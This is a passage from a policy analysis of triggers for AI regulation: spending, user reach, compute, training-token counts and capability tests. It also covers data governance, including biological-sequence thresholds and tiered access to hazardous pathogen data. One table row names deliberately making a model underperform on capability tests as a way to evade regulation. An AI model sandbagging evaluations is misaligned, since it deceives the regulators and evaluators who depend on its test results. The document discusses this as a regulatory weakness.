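A spending trigger could apply to the cost of one training run or to everything a developer spends on AI. Erben and colleagues consider the cost of a training run a feasible measure but see little benefit over compute. Regulators would have to decide whether that cost includes salaries and failed experiments. They would also have to adjust for the falling price of compute. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, the $7 million that buys 10^25 FLOP now will buy about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in five years.

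A developer's total spending covers more of what produces a capable model, including research, post-training and data. A spending threshold would also be harder to avoid by using a more efficient tokenizer or shifting effort from data to parameters. But it would apply to companies rather than models, so a large company's small translation model could face the same duties as its most advanced one unless the law added a second test. A small group that distilled a dangerous model cheaply would stay below the threshold.

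The number of users is a good proxy for harm that grows with use. If a widely used chatbot gives wrong medical advice, many people may act on it, even if the model was trained on little data. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another JRC study, which proposes using this measure, called "reach", as an indicator under the AI Act. Heim and Koessler rate its correlation as high for some risks and low for others. Criminals who steal an unreleased model can do serious damage with it even though it has no customers.

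Spending identifies developers that can afford compliance, and the number of users identifies products that many people rely on. Neither measure depends on how anyone defines a token.

| Trigger | Relation to dangerous ability | When the figure is available | How a developer could lower it without making the model safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Weak, since it ignores model size and content | Before training | Train a larger model on less data |
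| Training compute | Weak to moderate, since it ignores content and later use | Before training | Use better methods or distillation |
| Capability tests | Fairly direct, if the tests are good | During or after training | Make the model underperform |
| Developer's spending | Indirect | Before training, from budgets | Move costs to another company |
| Number of users | Strong for harm from wide use, weak for theft | Mostly after release | Difficult without losing customers |

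### Adding a token count to a compute filter

These measures have different weaknesses, so a combination could work better than any one alone. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. Hooker proposes an index of several measures, with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released that year. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act already lists tokens, compute, benchmarks and users, but has no formula for combining them.

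"Effective compute" combines training compute and efficiency in one number, an estimate of how much compute a model would have needed without improvements in methods. If a model trained on 2 × 10^24 FLOP matches an older one that needed 8 × 10^24, its effective compute is four times its actual compute. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation yet, because researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use or when to apply it.

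A rule could combine a token threshold with a compute threshold. Requiring a model to exceed both can only shrink the set of models that the compute threshold alone would cover, while requiring it to exceed either one can only expand that set.

The 13 models tested earlier, five of which scored above 140 on Epoch AI's index, show the difference.

| Rule | Capable models caught | Other models caught |
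|---|---|---|
| Compute over 10^25 FLOP | 0 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| Compute over 10^25 FLOP and more than 15 trillion tokens | 0 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| Compute over 10^25 FLOP or more than 30 trillion tokens | 2 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Compute over 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Compute over 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and more than 15 trillion tokens | 4 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Compute over 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and more than 20 trillion tokens | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
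| Compute over 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP or more than 20 trillion tokens | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

Adding a token count as an alternative trigger alongside the EU's current compute threshold would bring in Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-235B Thinking and Llama 4 Scout, as well as all the small Qwen3 models, which are outside this sample. Limiting the token trigger to models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP would exclude Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B but keep Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

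Lowering the compute threshold would work better than adding a token threshold. A compute threshold of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP covers all five capable models, and extending the rule to any model that exceeds a token threshold would only add a weaker one. Requiring models to exceed both thresholds would exempt some capable models. For example, a 15-trillion-token threshold would exempt DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the rule would still cover all three weaker models.

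The 3.5 × 10^24 figure comes from the scores of these same models, so it may not work on next year's. It would also cover many more models than the current threshold, which is the opposite of what Erben and colleagues recommend. The sample lacks the leading closed models, but most of them probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, in which case any of the compute-only rules would cover them without a token count.

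Adding a capability test after the compute filter would be more useful than adding a token count. A compute threshold of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would send eight of the 13 models to testing. A cut-off of 140 on the index would then exempt Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 4 Scout from further duties and leave the other five subject to them. No minimum token count could have exempted Llama 4 Scout without also exempting those five, because it trained on the most data of any model in the sample.

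## What could data measures do short of a stand-alone threshold?

The number of tokens used in training is a poor basis for deciding which models to regulate, but information about training data can still help a regulator. The content of the data is usually more informative than the amount, and an unusual token count is mainly a reason to ask what the data contains.

### The case for looking at data

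Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that risk comes from combining a model with particular data for a particular purpose, not from the model alone. They compare rules based on parameters or FLOP to rating an engine without considering its fuel. They suggest that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons, while a small model with the right data can match a much larger one.

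Their main example is image segmentation, in which a model marks the part of a picture that shows a given object. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a common test of how closely the marked regions match the correct ones. Google's PaliGemma, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored 73.4. In another example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model overtook GPT-3.5 at answering questions after being fine-tuned to use retrieved documents. They also show image classifiers improving from 81.8% to 84.4% accuracy in less than a year while using 42% fewer operations to classify each image, though this figure doesn't include the operations used in training.

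Gupta and colleagues took most of these numbers from other researchers' papers, and none of the comparisons changes the amount of data while keeping the model the same. The examples show that a small model can be excellent at one task, but they are weak evidence for the paper's claim about dataset size.

Part of the paper's argument even weakens the case for using total data volume. Models memorize unusual passages more readily than typical ones, so adding ordinary text does not reliably dilute the effect of a few harmful documents. The paper's definition of data also includes anything a user supplies after release, such as a company's internal database, which no training total covers. Its authors acknowledge that they have not yet defined a "data point".

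Some researchers propose a test instead of a fixed number. They suspect that a model first learns the form of good output, such as grammar, and that extra parameters help most at this stage, while better data helps more once the model is fluent. An evaluator would plot fluency against correctness for each risky task, and the developer could then shrink the model or remove specific training data. The method was still under development in 2024, and the fluency and correctness scores partly depend on each other.

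### Controls along the supply chain

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, make a case based on timing. Compute rules control resources, whatever the model learns with them, and evaluations find a dangerous ability only after training. Removing the relevant data could prevent the model from acquiring the ability at all. They recommend five main measures:

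- Data producers put "canary tokens", which are unique identifiers, into hazardous files. If a model can reproduce one, its developer probably trained it on that file.
- Developers filter harmful material out of their pre-training and post-training data.
- Above a certain threshold, developers and data vendors disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator.
- Developers and vendors protect their datasets, and their methods for generating synthetic data, against theft.
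- Vendors verify who is requesting certain datasets and tell the government.

Only the disclosure rule needs a threshold, which could be based on compute. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that data is hard to control because people can copy it endlessly, so they present these measures as an addition to compute rules and evaluations. Filtering also requires somebody to decide what is harmful. A developer may want to remove racist text, for example, but a model may need to be trained on some of it to recognize racism.

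Synthetic data creates another gap, since an unregulated model could generate the kind of material that a filter had removed. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could weaken both compute governance and data governance.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) repeats the point about small models trained on specific data and suggests combining data rules with compute rules. Compute use shows that a model was trained, but not what data it was trained on. Combining the rules works less well for the protein models described earlier or for *s1*, because such small training runs would hardly stand out in a cloud company's records.

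### One factor in a designation

Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider a dataset's size or quality when it decides whether to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a language model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, including 600 billion tokens of DNA and protein sequences. Training takes

6 × 40 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

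or 72% of the EU threshold. The dataset is both large and partly specialized, and the annex also mentions biological sequences as a type of input to consider.

The Commission should first check whether it needs to designate the model. If the company used a 200-billion-parameter model to generate 7 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, including discarded samples, that adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 10^25 FLOP, and above that the presumption of systemic risk applies without a designation.

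If the total stays below the threshold, the next step is to break down the data. The 600 billion sequence tokens might be about 12 passes over a dataset the size of the one in the protein experiments. They might come mostly from harmless bacteria, or include many viruses that infect humans.

The Commission would then need evidence of what the model can do. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so outperforming an old model that exceeded 10^25 FLOP should not be enough. A score of 140 on Epoch AI's index would put this model well above Llama 3.1 405B, at 129.1, but far below GPT-5.5, at 158.2. Under the annex, the Commission must also consider a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how well it learns new tasks, so a single benchmark score would not be enough.

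To find out whether the sequences matter, an evaluator could compare the finished model with a checkpoint saved before the company added them. If the company mixed them in from the start, it could train two small models, one with the sequences and one without, although small models may not show the full effect.

| Evidence | Would support designation | Would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the data | Many human viruses, with laboratory measurements | Mostly bacteria and plants |
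| General benchmarks | Close to the best current models | Close to Llama 3.1 405B |
| Biology tests, with tools and repeated attempts | Equal to the leading models, and much better than the earlier checkpoint | No better than the earlier checkpoint |
| Reach in the EU | At least 10,000 registered business users | A few dozen laboratories |

The hardest case would be a model that matches the leading models in biology but trails them in everything else. The Commission might argue that the model's impact is equivalent, but the company could reply that the Act's comparison is with general models. Designation can catch an unusual model that a compute threshold misses, but every case requires expert staff, access to the model and a decision that can survive a legal challenge.

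The AI Act might not cover a model trained only on biological sequences. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) notes that the Act does not regulate biological models separately. They count as general-purpose only if regulators read the definition broadly enough to include models that do several biological tasks. The EU Biotech Act that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would help close this gap by creating an advisory group to monitor biological models, issue alerts about "biological systemic risk" and refer cases to the bodies that enforce the AI Act.

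### A figure that developers report

Reporting an exact token count would take most developers little extra work, since they already need the number to plan training. A regulator could compare the count with the reported compute to find large inconsistencies, and use it to see how training methods are changing.

Token counts can help regulators spot discrepancies that compute totals alone would not reveal. Suppose a company's reported compute rises fourfold from one model to the next, while the number of tokens processed rises by half. If the company used all the compute for training, the number of active parameters must have risen by a factor of about 4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.7. If the company says the model is the same size as before, training accounts for only 1.5 of every 4 units of compute. The rest, about 63%, must have gone elsewhere, for example into generating synthetic data.

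Exact figures from the leading closed developers would also allow a better test of whether tokens predict capability.

The EU's disclosure template can't support this kind of analysis because its ranges are too wide. Regulators would need exact figures, given in confidence, with one definition of a token and separate totals for unique, repeated, synthetic and reinforcement-learning text. Even then, they could not tell from the figures whether a model was dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues propose giving the evaluator the datasets themselves, which would come closer to showing this but would also expose the company's trade secrets.

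### A trigger based on the kind of data

The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110 covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, and the clause, which GovInfo reproduces, gives no percentage. The 40-billion-parameter model above would have escaped it, since sequences make up only 2% of its training data. But the company spent

6 × 40 × 10^9 × 600 × 10^9 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

on those sequences, more than the order's whole threshold of 10^23.

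A better rule would count only the compute spent on sequences, so that developers could not avoid it by adding ordinary text. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cross the threshold after about 41 billion sequence tokens, less than 0.3% of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used. The rule would cover few additional models of that size, because most already exceed the general threshold.

The rule would still miss even the largest model in the protein experiments. A threshold low enough to cover it would probably also cover many academic projects. The rule would also miss a chatbot that learned virology from scientific papers, because papers are not sequence data.

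Most developers would have nothing to report. The others would need records of how much sequence data they used at each stage, and the regulator would need biologists who could check the labels. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether harmless sequences count. Counting them is simpler, but it puts a model trained on crop genomes in the same category as a model trained on human viruses.

### Access to hazardous datasets

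Unlike a trigger, which takes effect once a developer has the data, an access control can stop a dangerous user from getting it. The protein experiments strongly support such controls. Once they had the missing viral sequences, Maiwald and colleagues needed at most about $80 of chip time to undo the filtering of their largest model. At that price, compute is hardly an obstacle, and access to the data matters much more.

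In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL). Maiwald also co-wrote this paper, so the two works are not fully independent.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
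| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Scientists using data from the top two levels would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they could not remove its raw weights. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but not for training large AI models.

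An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which could depend on the family of pathogen, the traits that scientists measure and the quantity of data they collect. Quantity makes more sense here than in a general token threshold because the board would be comparing datasets of the same kind. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the amounts for later work.

Developers currently have to decide for themselves which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who also co-wrote the paper, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance identifies the risky data, so some companies make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data.

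The controls would add expense and delays. Secure environments with enough chips to train AI are expensive, so under the proposal, Congress would pay to build one. The delays could hurt science more than the expense. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, so the proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

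Delays would be most harmful during an epidemic, so the proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the system would have worked in the early days of the pandemic. An exemption would need to take effect quickly, because scientists most need to share data on a new virus before anyone knows how far it will spread.

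Experts also disagree about how much data to restrict. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization, considers it an open question whether controls can cover only human pathogen data or must extend to broader biological data. Wide restrictions could slow useful research because, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out, the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous volumes of general data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, says American biological data is already too fragmented and proposes managed access partly to connect it.

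The biggest limitation is that the governance plan covers only newly created data. Maiwald and colleagues took their viral sequences from a public database, so the plan would not have stopped anyone from repeating their $80 experiment. It could do more to control future laboratory measurements that link mutations to their effects. These measurements are expensive to produce, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect them to be especially useful for dangerous models. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because people could easily download a restricted dataset from a country that doesn't restrict it.

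If a model's training data is already public, a regulator could control access to the model instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes levels of access based on how risky a tool is and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. That could work for a tool that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.
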